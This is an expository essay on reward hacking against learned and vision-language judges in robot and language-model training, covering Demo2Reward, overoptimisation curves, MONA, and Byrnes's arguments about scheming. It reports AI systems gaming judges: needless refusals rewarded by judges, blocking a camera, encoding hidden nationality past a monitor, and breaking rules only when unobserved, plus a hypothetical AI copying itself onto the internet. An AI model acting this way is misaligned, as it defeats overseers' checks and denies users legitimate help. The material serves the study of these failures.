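Gumbsch and colleagues changed the instruction the judge receives instead of retraining the judge. Their method, Demo2Reward, responded to the nut-and-peg experiment in which the judge's rewards rose while the arm never completed the task. The judge was Qwen3-VL 8B, and its instruction was to evaluate whether the robot had picked up a nut and placed it onto a peg.

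In a test on three expert demonstrations, this judge accepted 5.3 per cent of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but only 0.6 per cent of those in which the nut was already on the peg. So $t-f$ is negative, despite a true-negative rate of almost 95 per cent. If these rates held during training, the arm would earn less reward on average by finishing the task more often.

Demo2Reward starts by cutting each demonstration into clips. A demonstration of 100 steps gives 100 clips, all starting at the first step and each ending one step later than the one before. A person labels the steps at which the task is complete, so each clip is an example of success or failure depending on where it ends. Three demonstrations can therefore supply up to 300 examples, though neighbouring clips are nearly identical, so they aren't independent tests.

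A second VLM then tries to improve the instruction. It receives a labelled demonstration, the current instruction, the judge's error rates and five examples of the judge's mistakes, and it writes a new version. The system tests the judge with the new instruction on all the clips and keeps the instruction only if the following score goes up:

$$\text{true-negative rate}+0.01\times\text{true-positive rate}$$

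After 100 rounds, the instruction stays fixed and the agent begins training. The judge needs no extra computation during that training.

Because the true-positive rate has a small weight, accepting one more failure in every hundred lowers the score as much as missing every success. A judge that rejects everything scores exactly 1.00, the same as one that accepts every success and 1 per cent of failures. The search can therefore get stuck on an instruction that makes the judge reject everything, because a new instruction scores higher only if it accepts some successes with almost no false positives. Gumbsch and colleagues found that the search rarely recovered from this. They ran the search ten times for each task, using two models to write the instructions, and kept the instruction with the highest score.

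The table shows the share of clips that the judge accepted on four tasks.

| Task | Finished, before | Unfinished, before | Finished, after | Unfinished, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% | 26.1% | 68.8% | 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% | 5.3% | 14.9% | 0% |
| Fit a square nut onto a square peg | 33.3% | 1.4% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 41.3% | 0% |

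With equal weights on the two rates, the original instruction would have scored higher than the new one for both the can and the square nut. Yet the robots trained with the new instruction succeeded more often on both tasks. This result, from a different judge and different tasks, supports Huang and colleagues' finding that false positives do more harm.

A judge that misses most successes works only if the agent succeeds fairly often. If an arm succeeds in 2 per cent of its attempts and the judge accepts 14.9 per cent of successes, the arm is rewarded for a real success about once in 335 attempts. Gumbsch and colleagues used two training methods that rely on demonstrations to speed up learning, so their robots didn't have to find success by chance. The low acceptance rates may also overstate how many successes the judge misses. Some of the finished clips probably end with the gripper still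 holding the object, which the judge should reject under several of the new instructions. During training, by contrast, the judge usually saw only complete attempts.

On four *Meta-World* tasks, even agents trained on the true reward reached peak success rates of about 60 to 80 per cent. Demo2Reward raised the success rate by up to 40 per cent over the unadjusted judge, and came close to the true reward on pushing a mug under a coffee machine. It also matched or beat the unadjusted judge with a second training algorithm. Repeating the search gave different instructions but similar final success rates.

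The researchers used ten demonstrations to adjust the instruction for a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, the robot succeeded 20 per cent more often than one trained with the original instruction, and about as often as one trained with a hand-written reward. They counted an attempt as a success if the gripper was within 2.5 cm of a target sideways and 3.5 cm vertically. A robot still holding the lid slightly above the pot could pass this test, even though the instruction required it to have let go.

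Other attempts to improve the judge didn't work as well. On two test tasks, a model with 32 billion parameters was no better than the one with 8 billion, and sometimes worse. The trained robots also did worse when the judge had to explain its answer or received an example of a successful attempt, or the full video instead of five frames. A larger judge, or one with more information, doesn't necessarily give better rewards.

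### Instructions that no longer say what people mean

Some of the new instructions only make the task's requirements more precise. For the nut and the peg, the judge must check that the nut is "fully seated" on the peg with no visible gap. Others differ from the original goal in odd ways. One version of the instruction for closing a box with its cover requires the box to be lifted off the table. The instruction for the coffee machine requires a small green dot near the spout, which is probably the simulator's marker for the target. Another instruction describes a blue stick as red.

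Gumbsch and colleagues explain that such descriptions make the VLM's answers more reliable because they fit the way it perceives the scene. But they also weaken the advantage of using human concepts. The builder started with a sentence that people would understand, and the search replaced it with one that gets the right answers from this judge on these recordings. A person following the instruction about the box would reject a box that was properly closed but still on the table. If the camera moves or the green dot disappears, the new instruction may fail where the original would still make sense. The researchers acknowledge this risk of fitting the instruction too closely to a few demonstrations, and suggest using several camera angles or penalising instructions that stray too far from the original.

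The zeros in the table also come from the same clips that the search used to choose the instructions. Ten searches of 100 rounds try about 1,000 instructions, so the best one may have scored well partly by luck. Only the training results show that the improvement carried over to new attempts.

### A test procedure

A builder can combine these lessons into a test, in the following order.

1. Define success in terms that someone could check without the judge. For the nut and the peg, this means that the peg passes through the hole, the gripper has let go, and the other parts are still on the table. The labels should come from a better source than the judge's own view, such as the simulator's data, a second camera or a person who can touch the nut.

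2. Collect recordings with the camera that the judge will use. They should include demonstrations cut into clips and many attempts by the starting policy, since its failures are the ones the judge will see first. The builder should also stage near misses, such as a nut held above the peg, a nut leaning against it, the wrong nut on the peg, and an arm that blocks the camera.

3. Set some recordings aside. The builder can use the rest to adjust the instruction or the threshold, but should measure the final error rates only on the recordings set aside. Clips from one demonstration should all go into the same group, because they are too similar to test each other.

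4. Measure the true-positive and true-negative rates separately, and count the false positives for each kind of failure. A judge that accepts every leaning nut needs fixing even if leaning nuts make up only 1 per cent of the recordings.

5. Calculate the precision at the starting policy's success rate, and use the $3/n$ rule to check whether the test included enough failures to support it. The builder should also calculate how often the agent will get a real reward, to rule out a judge so strict that the agent learns nothing.

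6. Alter the recordings and the instructions. The judge should change its answer when the video runs backwards, the end is missing or the instruction names a different object, and it should keep its answer when only the wording changes.

7. Train an agent briefly, then have a person check the attempts with the highest rewards against the definition from the first step. Any false positives go into the test set, and the builder repeats the procedure with a repaired judge and a fresh agent.

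A judge that passes the first six steps may still become unreliable during training, because the agent may discover tricks that don't appear in the demonstrations, past attempts or staged failures.

Suppose the starting policy leans the nut against the peg once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge always accepts it. A test on 1,500 attempts has an 86 per cent chance of containing no leaning nut, so the judge could pass with a perfect record. But if the agent is rewarded for leaning the nut during training, it will do so more often, and the error rate from the test will no longer apply. The seventh step can catch this only if the short run lasts long enough for the agent to find the trick.

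## What happens to the judge's mistakes as the agent trains

An arm that at first leaves the nut leaning against the peg once in 10,000 attempts can end up doing so usually, even if it has no model of the judge. Suppose the arm really succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts at first, and the judge accepts 90 per cent of real successes, every leaning nut and no other failure. After each round of attempts, the builder trains the arm to imitate the attempts the judge accepted. For simplicity, assume the arm imitates them perfectly.

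The first round sharply raises the arm's real success rate, to 99.4 per cent, because the accepted attempts contain 180 real successes for every leaning nut. But every later round keeps all the leaning nuts and only 90 per cent of the real successes. After 50 rounds, about half of the attempts end with a leaning nut, and after 100 rounds more than 99 per cent do. Over the same period, the share of attempts that the judge accepts rises from 90 per cent to almost 100.

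### How much of the gain is real

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, and their errors vary in size. Let the score $S$ be the true quality $Q$ of an attempt plus an error $E$ that averages zero and has nothing to do with quality. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the expected quality of an attempt with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q\mid S=s]=\mu+(s-\mu)\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q)+\operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

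where $\mu$ is the average quality and $\operatorname{Var}$ is the variance, a measure of spread. When the two spreads are equal, the fraction is one half.

Suppose attempts have an average quality of 50 points, and quality and the judge's error both have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the builder picks the best-scoring of 100 attempts, it will have a score of about 85 but a real quality of about 68. The best-scoring of 10,000 attempts will have a score of about 104 and a real quality of about 77. Half of the apparent gain is error in both cases, but choosing from more attempts still finds a better one.

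The result is very different if the error has heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the attempts are the same, but the error exceeds 100 points once in 100 attempts and 1,000 points once in 10,000 (the chance of exceeding $x$ is $(10/x)^2$). The best-scoring of 100 attempts is then only about 3 points better than an average attempt, and the best-scoring of 10,000 only about 0.3 points better, because the top score nearly always comes from a huge error unrelated to quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove more generally that if the error is independent of quality and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the expected quality of the selected attempts falls back to the average as the required score rises.

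A judge that grades from 1 to 5 can't make an error of 1,000 points, and Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded reward prevents this particular collapse. It doesn't prevent the failure with the leaning nut, where each error was worth at most one point but the arm learned to cause it every time.

### The measured curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to true quality as a language model trains against a learned reward. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences, then optimised a language model against one of these and tracked the gold score.

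To measure how far training had changed the language model, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

This is zero if the two behave identically. For an arm that always does what it used to do once in 10,000 attempts, the value is $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2.

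The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The whole gain has gone by the time $d$ is about 2.7 times as large as at the peak.

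Larger reward models and more training data each gave a higher peak and a slower decline, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model being trained mattered less. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Independent normal error can't explain the decline, since it would only slow the rise. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that training moves the policy towards answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. The error then depends on the policy's behaviour, which training can change.

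*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and the 2022 formula fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline and may have made it worse.

### Judges that reason before scoring

The reward models of 2022 output a number directly. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer judges, some of which write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 9. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and the judges were smaller Qwen3 models trained to agree with it.

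When judges scored without reasoning, most policies eventually got the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Increasing the judge from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters delayed the decline and raised the peak, but every policy ended up exploiting its judge. Giving the judge a checklist for each request improved its agreement with the gold judge, but the policies still ended up exploiting it.

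With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose too, slowly for 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster. One policy trained this way had learned to refuse ordinary requests in a way that judges rated highly, and it did so in all of the more than 100 answers the researchers inspected. The trick still worked after they rewrote the gold judge's instructions to target it.

The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On the creative-writing section of a standard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time. The trick doesn't always carry over, as policies that started from two other models did less well on that section.

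Tests on fixed examples before training did not predict this outcome. The reasoning judge behind this policy had an agreement score of 86 with the gold judge, where 100 is perfect, and the largest judge without reasoning had 88, yet the two led to very different policies. This result also raises a doubt about the 2022 curve. Its gold standard was a model too, so people might have judged that the decline began earlier or later than the gold score indicated.

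### Reward hacking with pictures

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, studied models that answer questions about images. In their main task, the model has to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters and compared three rewards, all computed by simple programs:

- The decision reward depends mainly on whether the model answered or refused.
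- The answer-keyword reward also gives points for words that appear in a reference answer.
- The picture-keyword reward adds points for naming things in the image and subtracts points for words found in neither the image's list of contents nor the reference answer.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then estimated the share of answers that showed reward hacking, such as needless refusals and stock phrases. It also scored each answer from 0 to 10 alongside the one given before reinforcement learning, to find the share that got worse. This comparison is better evidence that training did the damage, because a model can refuse needlessly before any reinforcement learning.

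The table gives the results for questions that were clearly harmless or clearly risky.

| Model size | Hacking, decision reward | Hacking, answer-keyword reward | Hacking, picture-keyword reward | Answers that got worse, answer-keyword reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
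| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

The published values of the decision reward explain much of the needless refusing. Refusing a risky question earns 3 points and answering it loses 3, while answering a harmless question earns only 1.5 and refusing it loses 1.5. An unsure model therefore scores better on average by refusing whenever its estimate of the chance of risk is above one in three. The reward also deducts 0.01 points per word, so if an answer takes 100 words and a refusal takes 10, the threshold drops to about 23 per cent. About 36 per cent of the training questions were risky, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would have scored best by refusing everything.

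Larger models hacked less, but under the decision reward 54.9 per cent of the largest model's answers were still worse than before. The answer-keyword reward improved the average answer at every model size, though between a quarter and two-fifths of answers got worse. Adding borderline questions increased hacking. With the smallest model and the decision reward, the rate rose from 42.6 to 48.1 per cent.

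The picture-keyword reward has more information than the answer-keyword reward, yet it did worse at all four sizes. A model can earn the picture-keyword reward by naming objects without using them to answer the question. Yao and colleagues then replaced the keywords with a VLM judge, on questions about charts, and the hacking rate fell from 10.0 to 8.5 per cent. They conclude that extra visual evidence helps only if the check is reliable. That is plausible, but the comparison is weak because the task changed along with the check, and the same model judged the training and measured the hacking.

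The same paper also compared three training algorithms under a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 points to one stock refusal and a negative score to most other answers. GRPO, which uses the same group formula as World-Gymnast, had hacking rates of 48 to 53 per cent. RLOO, which doesn't divide by the group's spread, had rates of 67 to 68 per cent. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2 per cent with the smallest model to 45.5 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter one. Dividing by the spread probably dampens extreme rewards. Few real rewards are this lopsided, though, so the ranking may not hold for ordinary ones.

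### From answering questions to moving an arm

Some of these failures can't occur in the same form with a robot. A language model's answer goes straight into the judge's input, so training can find wording that affects the judge. A robot arm can affect a visual judge only through the camera image, and physics limits how the arm can change that image.

In another respect, the arm has more room to exploit the judge's mistakes. The model in the experiments by Yao and colleagues could only misdescribe a fixed picture, whereas an arm can spend several steps producing the picture that the judge evaluates. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, sort reward hacking by what the policy exploits: superficial features of an answer, shortcuts in reasoning, weaknesses of the evaluator, or the environment in which the evaluation takes place. Camera tricks belong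 to the last group, which question-answering experiments hardly cover.

The amount of training also differs. The policies in the study of reasoning judges each produced more than a million answers, while the real arm in *RoboReward* made roughly 86 full-length attempts. A real robot may stop training long before it reaches the falling part of the curve. Simulated robots can make millions of attempts, and the problem has already appeared in simulation. For example, the rewards for Gumbsch and colleagues' simulated arm rose even though it never put the nut on the peg.

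The general mechanism therefore carries over, because it requires only a judge that makes errors and a policy that can learn to trigger them repeatedly. The hacking rates and the ranking of algorithms probably don't carry over. Nobody seems to have measured a curve like Gao and colleagues' for a robot with a VLM judge.

### Staying close to a trusted policy

The commonest remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from a policy that the builder trusts, usually the one that training started from:

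$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in the formula for the curve. The penalty is based on the assumption that the judge is most accurate on familiar behaviour. The best policy under this rule multiplies the trusted policy's probability for each kind of attempt by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

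This can work well. The table applies the rule to the arm from the start of this section, which succeeds in 2 per cent of attempts and leans the nut once in 10,000 attempts.

| Strength of penalty ($\beta$) | Real successes | Leaning nuts | Other failures | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11% | 0.1% | 89% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 57% | 43% | 0% | 94% |
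| 0.01 | 0.9% | 99% | 0% | 99.9% |

A penalty of 0.1 gives nearly the best possible result, because the trusted policy succeeds 200 times as often as it leans the nut. A stronger penalty prevents most of the learning, and with a weaker one the agent ends up mostly leaning the nut. The judge's acceptance rate rises with each row down the table, so the builder can't use it to choose $\beta$.

The penalty has worked less well in experiments. In the 2022 study, it had about the same effect as stopping early. At any distance from the starting policy, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. Liu and colleagues found that the penalty didn't prevent reward hacking by policies trained with judges that don't reason. The picture-question models also hacked their rewards despite a penalty of 0.04.

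The penalty is almost completely ineffective when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed. In the earlier example, errors above 1,000 points occur once in 10,000 attempts and average 2,000 points. A policy that raises their frequency to once in 100 attempts gains about 20 points on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.036. Raising the frequency of errors above 10,000 points from one in a million to one in a thousand gives the same gain with a divergence of only 0.006. A policy can therefore get a very high average score with no improvement in true quality, while staying as close to the trusted policy as the builder likes.

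Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. In their theoretical model, true quality can rise without limit if the tails are light, the errors are independent, and the penalty is weak enough. But they doubt that real errors are independent, and suggest that this lack of independence explains why Gao and colleagues still saw a decline.

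The penalty takes little computation, but it requires a trusted policy that already does roughly the right thing, and it holds back good new behaviour as much as bad. Robots add a further difficulty, because a small change in movement can have a large effect. An arm that swings 2 cm wider may be very close to the trusted policy by this measure and still knock over the gauge.

### Combining judges and retraining them

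A builder can also use several judges and reward an attempt only if all of them accept it. Before training, a second judge rejects many of the first one's false positives, though fewer if their errors are correlated. But requiring both to accept also means missing more real successes, and it doubles the number of judgements.

Once the arm trains against the pair, it gets no reward for a failure that only one judge wrongly accepts, so it learns from the failures that both accept. Even if those are rare at the start, training can make them common, as it did with the leaning nut. The refusals that both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 accepted show that judges from different model families can share such a weakness, though both models were from OpenAI. Combining judges therefore delays the problem, and delays it longer when the judges use different evidence, such as a second camera or a force sensor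 in the gripper.

Retraining deals with the changed behaviour directly. The builder collects recent attempts, gets labels for them from a more reliable source, and trains the judge on them before the agent continues. A judge that has learned from a hundred leaning nuts labelled as failures will probably stop accepting them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If the builder divides training into $k$ equal parts and retrains the reward model for each, the final gold score rises by

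$$\beta\,d\log k$$

with $\beta$ from the curve. This assumes that every new reward model is as good on the new behaviour as the first one was on the old, which can't remain true for ever. Retraining also does nothing about random error of the kind in the worked example, since a new judge will have random errors too.

The labels are the main expense in retraining the judge. They have to come from outside the judge, or it will relearn its own mistakes. Wang and colleagues also warn in their survey that a policy and its judge can adapt to each other while keeping the blind spots they share. If neither the judge nor the source of the labels can detect a cracked hinge, more retraining won't help the judge find it.

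### Looking at attempts and stopping in time

Human checks worked in the study of reasoning judges, where people reading the answers found the problem that two strong models had missed. Even 60 random checks will probably reveal a problem if 5 per cent of the accepted attempts are false, according to the $3/n$ rule for testing a judge.

The builder has to repeat the checks throughout training, because a policy can behave well for hundreds of steps before it finds a trick that fools the judge. The people doing the checks also need better evidence than the judge has, or a trick like the hovering hand will fool them too.

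Stopping training early keeps the gains made while the real success rate is still rising. In the imitation example, an arm that stops after ten rounds has a real success rate of 98.6 per cent. Its judge accepts about 90 per cent of its attempts and would accept more if training continued, so the builder needs an independent measure to know when to stop. Stopping early also does not correct errors the policy has already learned, and it gives up any real improvement that a better judge would have allowed.

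### Approving one step at a time

The remedies so far limit how long or how far the agent can pursue the judge's errors. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change what the agent can gain from them. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come later, so an agent can learn to take a first step whose only use is to corrupt a later evaluation. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains each action $a$ in situation $s$ only on

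$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without looking at what followed. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

The researchers tested this in three small environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned reward for passing those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it got less reward in training but wrote better programs. The set-up is rather artificial, because the model started with instructions to program badly so that training had something to improve.

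In the second, a language model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality. Its summaries varied in wording with nationality in ways a monitoring model missed, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model scored about as well as is possible without nationality, and the swap did not change its score.

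The third environment is the closest to a robot's task. An agent on a grid has to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the attempt when it detects the box going in. The agent gets 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per step, so a second box is worth up to 100 extra steps. With ordinary training, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. With MONA, it pushed in a single box, as intended, because blocking the camera earned no approval and the later points didn't count towards that move.

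The approval has to be a forecast of how the action will turn out. When the researchers instead based it on the result of letting a fixed copy of the loan model finish the task, the hidden use of nationality returned. A builder who asks a VLM to approve each step should therefore show it the situation and the proposed action, not a video of the outcome.

MONA doesn't protect against a trick that fits into a single step. If "place the nut on the peg" is one step and the judge accepts a leaning nut, the arm will learn to lean it. Builders can make the steps smaller, but judging steps is hard too. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models that score each step of a solution can lead to severe reward hacking, possibly because they have too few labelled steps to learn from.

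Training an agent this way also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn a good plan that the overseer fails to appreciate, such as the famous AlphaGo move that experts first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They suggest trying better monitoring first and reserving MONA for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

### Signs to watch during training

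The main sign is a widening gap between the success rate the judge reports and one measured independently, for example by a person who inspects the peg after a random sample of attempts. A constant gap may only mean that the judge is lenient. If the judged rate rises while the measured rate stays level or falls, training is selecting for the judge's errors.

Several other signs are cheaper to monitor, and each is a reason to inspect attempts by hand:

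- The score climbs suddenly after a long slow stretch. This may be a real breakthrough, but the policies with reasoning judges showed the same jump when they found their trick.
- Failures are more common among the attempts whose scores rose than among attempts in general. Yao and colleagues call this the newly rewarded failure rate and recommend tracking it.
- The agent starts doing nearly the same thing whatever the situation, as the picture-question models did with their stock refusals.
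- Almost every attempt gets the maximum score, although the task is still hard for people or for other robots.
- The result changes when the builder alters something that shouldn't matter, such as the nationality on a loan form or the position of a lamp near the peg.

None of these is reliable alone, and the independent measure also has limits. With 100 inspected attempts, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a small gap may be due to chance. Using this measure to decide when to stop training also inflates the result. If 20 saved versions of a policy all succeed half the time, and the builder inspects 100 attempts by each, the best of them will appear to succeed about 59 per cent of the time. The builder needs a fresh set of attempts to estimate how well the chosen version really works.

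## Whether language-based goals would hold for a much more capable learner

People can correct today's robots because they can see the leaning nut on the peg and stop the training, and the robot does nothing to prevent them. Steven Byrnes argues that a much more capable learner would plan around such corrections. A goal stated in words could then fail in a way that the learner's builders couldn't repair.

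His argument is about brain-like AGI, which nobody has built. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he describes it as AI that can invent technologies and carry out large projects using the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. He expects it to be a new kind of reinforcement learning with a world model and a critic, and to keep learning while it operates. It would be more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games by planning with a learned model, than like a chatbot.

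The argument is that reinforcement would have to build this system's behaviour from scratch instead of starting from human behaviour, so any judge that supplied the reward would face much stronger optimisation pressure than the judges that help train chatbots. On this view, a judge of behaviour can't distinguish an agent that avoids doing harm from one that avoids getting caught, and letting users adjust the reward doesn't help if every reward they can choose has this kind of flaw.

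### Behaviour with nothing to imitate

According to Byrnes, when a language model of 2025 produced a useful step in a difficult piece of work, it almost always did so because a person would have written something like it in similar circumstances. He says a brain-like AGI would instead produce the step because it belonged to a plan that the AGI's critic rated highly, based on past rewards.

He illustrates this with invented numbers for a hard mathematical proof. A network with random weights might produce a correct proof with probability $10^{-50}$. Pretraining raises this to 0.1 per cent, training on human or AI feedback to 1 per cent, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to 30 per cent. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes

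$$\log_2\frac{10^{-3}}{10^{-50}}\approx 156$$

bits, and all the later training contributes $\log_2(0.3/0.001)\approx 8$. The later training makes the model 300 times more likely to succeed, but pretraining still accounts for 95 per cent of the bits.

Pretraining copies human behaviour, including a good deal of ordinary decency, but brain-like AGI wouldn't acquire decency by copying. Byrnes imagines an agent without social instincts that sees a man queue and get ice cream. The agent learns how to get ice cream, but it will join the queue only if its critic already assigns ice cream a high value. Similarly, it could learn to predict exactly how upset people will be about a broken gauge without its critic assigning broken gauges a lower value.

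Experiments support this for agents that learn from reward alone. The NetHack agent that trained only on the game score nearly always killed its own pet, because doing so raised its score and nothing in its training discouraged it. The claim that the most capable future systems will learn this way is a forecast, and many current agents, including SIMA 2 and the robot that practised in WorldGym, start by imitating people.

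Byrnes also says that his account of language models may stop being true as developers use more reinforcement learning, and that he would then worry about them more. In his sketch, pretraining produces mostly good behaviour that stays good, some that is incoherent or rude, and a little that looks good only until there is a chance to do harm. Training on feedback removes the incoherent or rude behaviour but doesn't change the ratio of good to deceptive behaviour, because the two look the same. Training for success by any means then raises the share of deceptive behaviour.

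Byrnes hasn't measured any of these shares. He relies partly on a general argument and partly on users' reports that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI risk research group Redwood Research, also mentions early signs of motives that resemble reward-seeking.

### A judge that understands the request

In the 2010s, people who worried about reinforcement learning often imagined an AI that followed its instructions literally, like a genie. Byrnes still worries about this because programmers write reward functions in code, which runs as written even when they meant something else.

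A commenter on *Foom & Doom 2* replied that the specification can now be in natural language. A language model can act as judge, or apply a written list of principles, as in constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on feedback from a model. This reply works well against the worry that an agent will follow its goal too literally. A program that counts paperclips would reward an agent for turning a hospital into a paperclip factory, but almost any language model would reject that plan if someone described it. The commenter accepted that an agent much smarter than the judge would find loopholes, but thought the method might work up to somewhat above human ability.

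Byrnes answers that a language-model judge works in chatbot training because the training optimises against it only gently. The model can already behave helpfully, so the judge only has to make that behaviour more common, and a penalty usually keeps the model close to its starting point. Brain-like AGI has no useful starting behaviour to stay close to. An equally strong penalty would leave it "writhing around", and a weaker one would let it find the judge's mistakes. He thinks a penalty for unfamiliar behaviour wouldn't solve this, because it would also suppress the new ideas that make such a system worth building.

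Another commenter argued that words leave many details open, and that a strong optimiser will fill them in to suit itself. One reply was that 500 lines of Python have unintended loopholes too, and the commenter agreed. Neither language nor code is safe in itself. Byrnes expects a good reward function for brain-like AGI to look more like readable code than like a trained classifier.

The curve Gao and colleagues measured supports the claim that strong optimisation defeats a learned judge, but it doesn't show that the result would be dangerous. Byrnes imagines a critic objecting that a language model pushed too far just prints "bean bean bean", which harms nobody. He answers that a language model gets its abilities from pretraining, so reinforcement that goes wrong makes it less capable. In brain-like AGI, the abilities would come from reinforcement, so the system could pursue a strange goal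 competently.

There is some evidence, though limited, that learners can competently exploit a judge's mistakes. The policy that Liu and colleagues trained against a reasoning judge wrote fluent refusals that also fooled GPT-4.1, and the NetHack agent survived for thousands of turns to fake its meeting with the Oracle. Both learners were narrow, and nobody has shown a system with general abilities pursuing a judge's mistake across many kinds of task.

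### Judges that nobody is trying to fool

The first commenter also suggested that a judge with known weaknesses can be safe if the learner seldom has a reason to look for them. The human brain seems to have a crude built-in detector for spiders. A toy spider can fool it, but this rarely matters because hardly anything in ordinary life is designed to do so. A builder could likewise use a language model only where the agent gains little from the model's wrong answers.

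For example, a model could sort incoming requests by topic without affecting the agent's reward. Using a model as a safety alarm that lowers the reward would be harder, because the agent would gain whenever the alarm failed.

Humans are an example of what can happen when a learner does gain from triggering a crude detector. In another discussion, Byrnes listed ice cream, video games, social media and fentanyl, none of which existed 100,000 years ago. People developed or spread them because they strongly trigger rewards that evolved for other things. This took many generations and much deliberate effort, so the example doesn't show how soon a single artificial learner would do the same.

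### Avoiding harm and avoiding detection

*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) uses "behaviorist" for any reward that depends only on the agent's outward behaviour and the state of the world. This covers nearly all rewards in current use, including a language model's score for a video. If such a reward includes a penalty for lying, the agent receives it only when the judge detects the lie, so in effect the penalty is for getting caught.

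Suppose a robot arm can save time worth 0.2 points by knocking over the glass gauge next to the peg. The judge deducts 2 points if the video shows the gauge breaking, and the gauge is in view in 90 per cent of attempts.

| What the arm does | Average gain over working carefully |
|---|---|
| Knocks the gauge over every time | $0.2-0.9\times2=-1.6$ |
| Knocks it over only when it is out of view | $0.1\times0.2=+0.02$ |
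| Never knocks it over | 0 |

An arm that can't tell whether the gauge is in view will learn not to break it, but a more capable arm that can tell will learn to break it only when it is out of view. Raising the penalty to 200 points does not change the more capable arm's behavior, because that arm never incurs the penalty.

Byrnes thinks the learner will pick up an exception to "leave the gauge alone" if the exception affects the reward, even though the rule is simpler without it. MuZero's critic, for instance, can learn that touching a ghost in Pac-Man is bad except when the ghost turns blue.

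Farquhar and colleagues produced this effect in their small experiments with the blocked camera and the loan summaries. The results support the claim that reinforcement can teach an agent to avoid detection, at least when the judge has a weakness the agent can exploit.

Byrnes predicts that an AI that has often broken small rules unnoticed will come to favour breaking rules unnoticed in general. He argues that if it were sure it wouldn't be caught, it would copy itself onto the internet to gather money and computing power, since these would help it get almost any kind of reward. He grants that this argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning usually doesn't find the best possible strategy.

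He also originally stressed that there is a smooth path from flattery through manipulation to outright deception. After comments from Rohin Shah, he emphasized this less and noted that it wasn't decisive.

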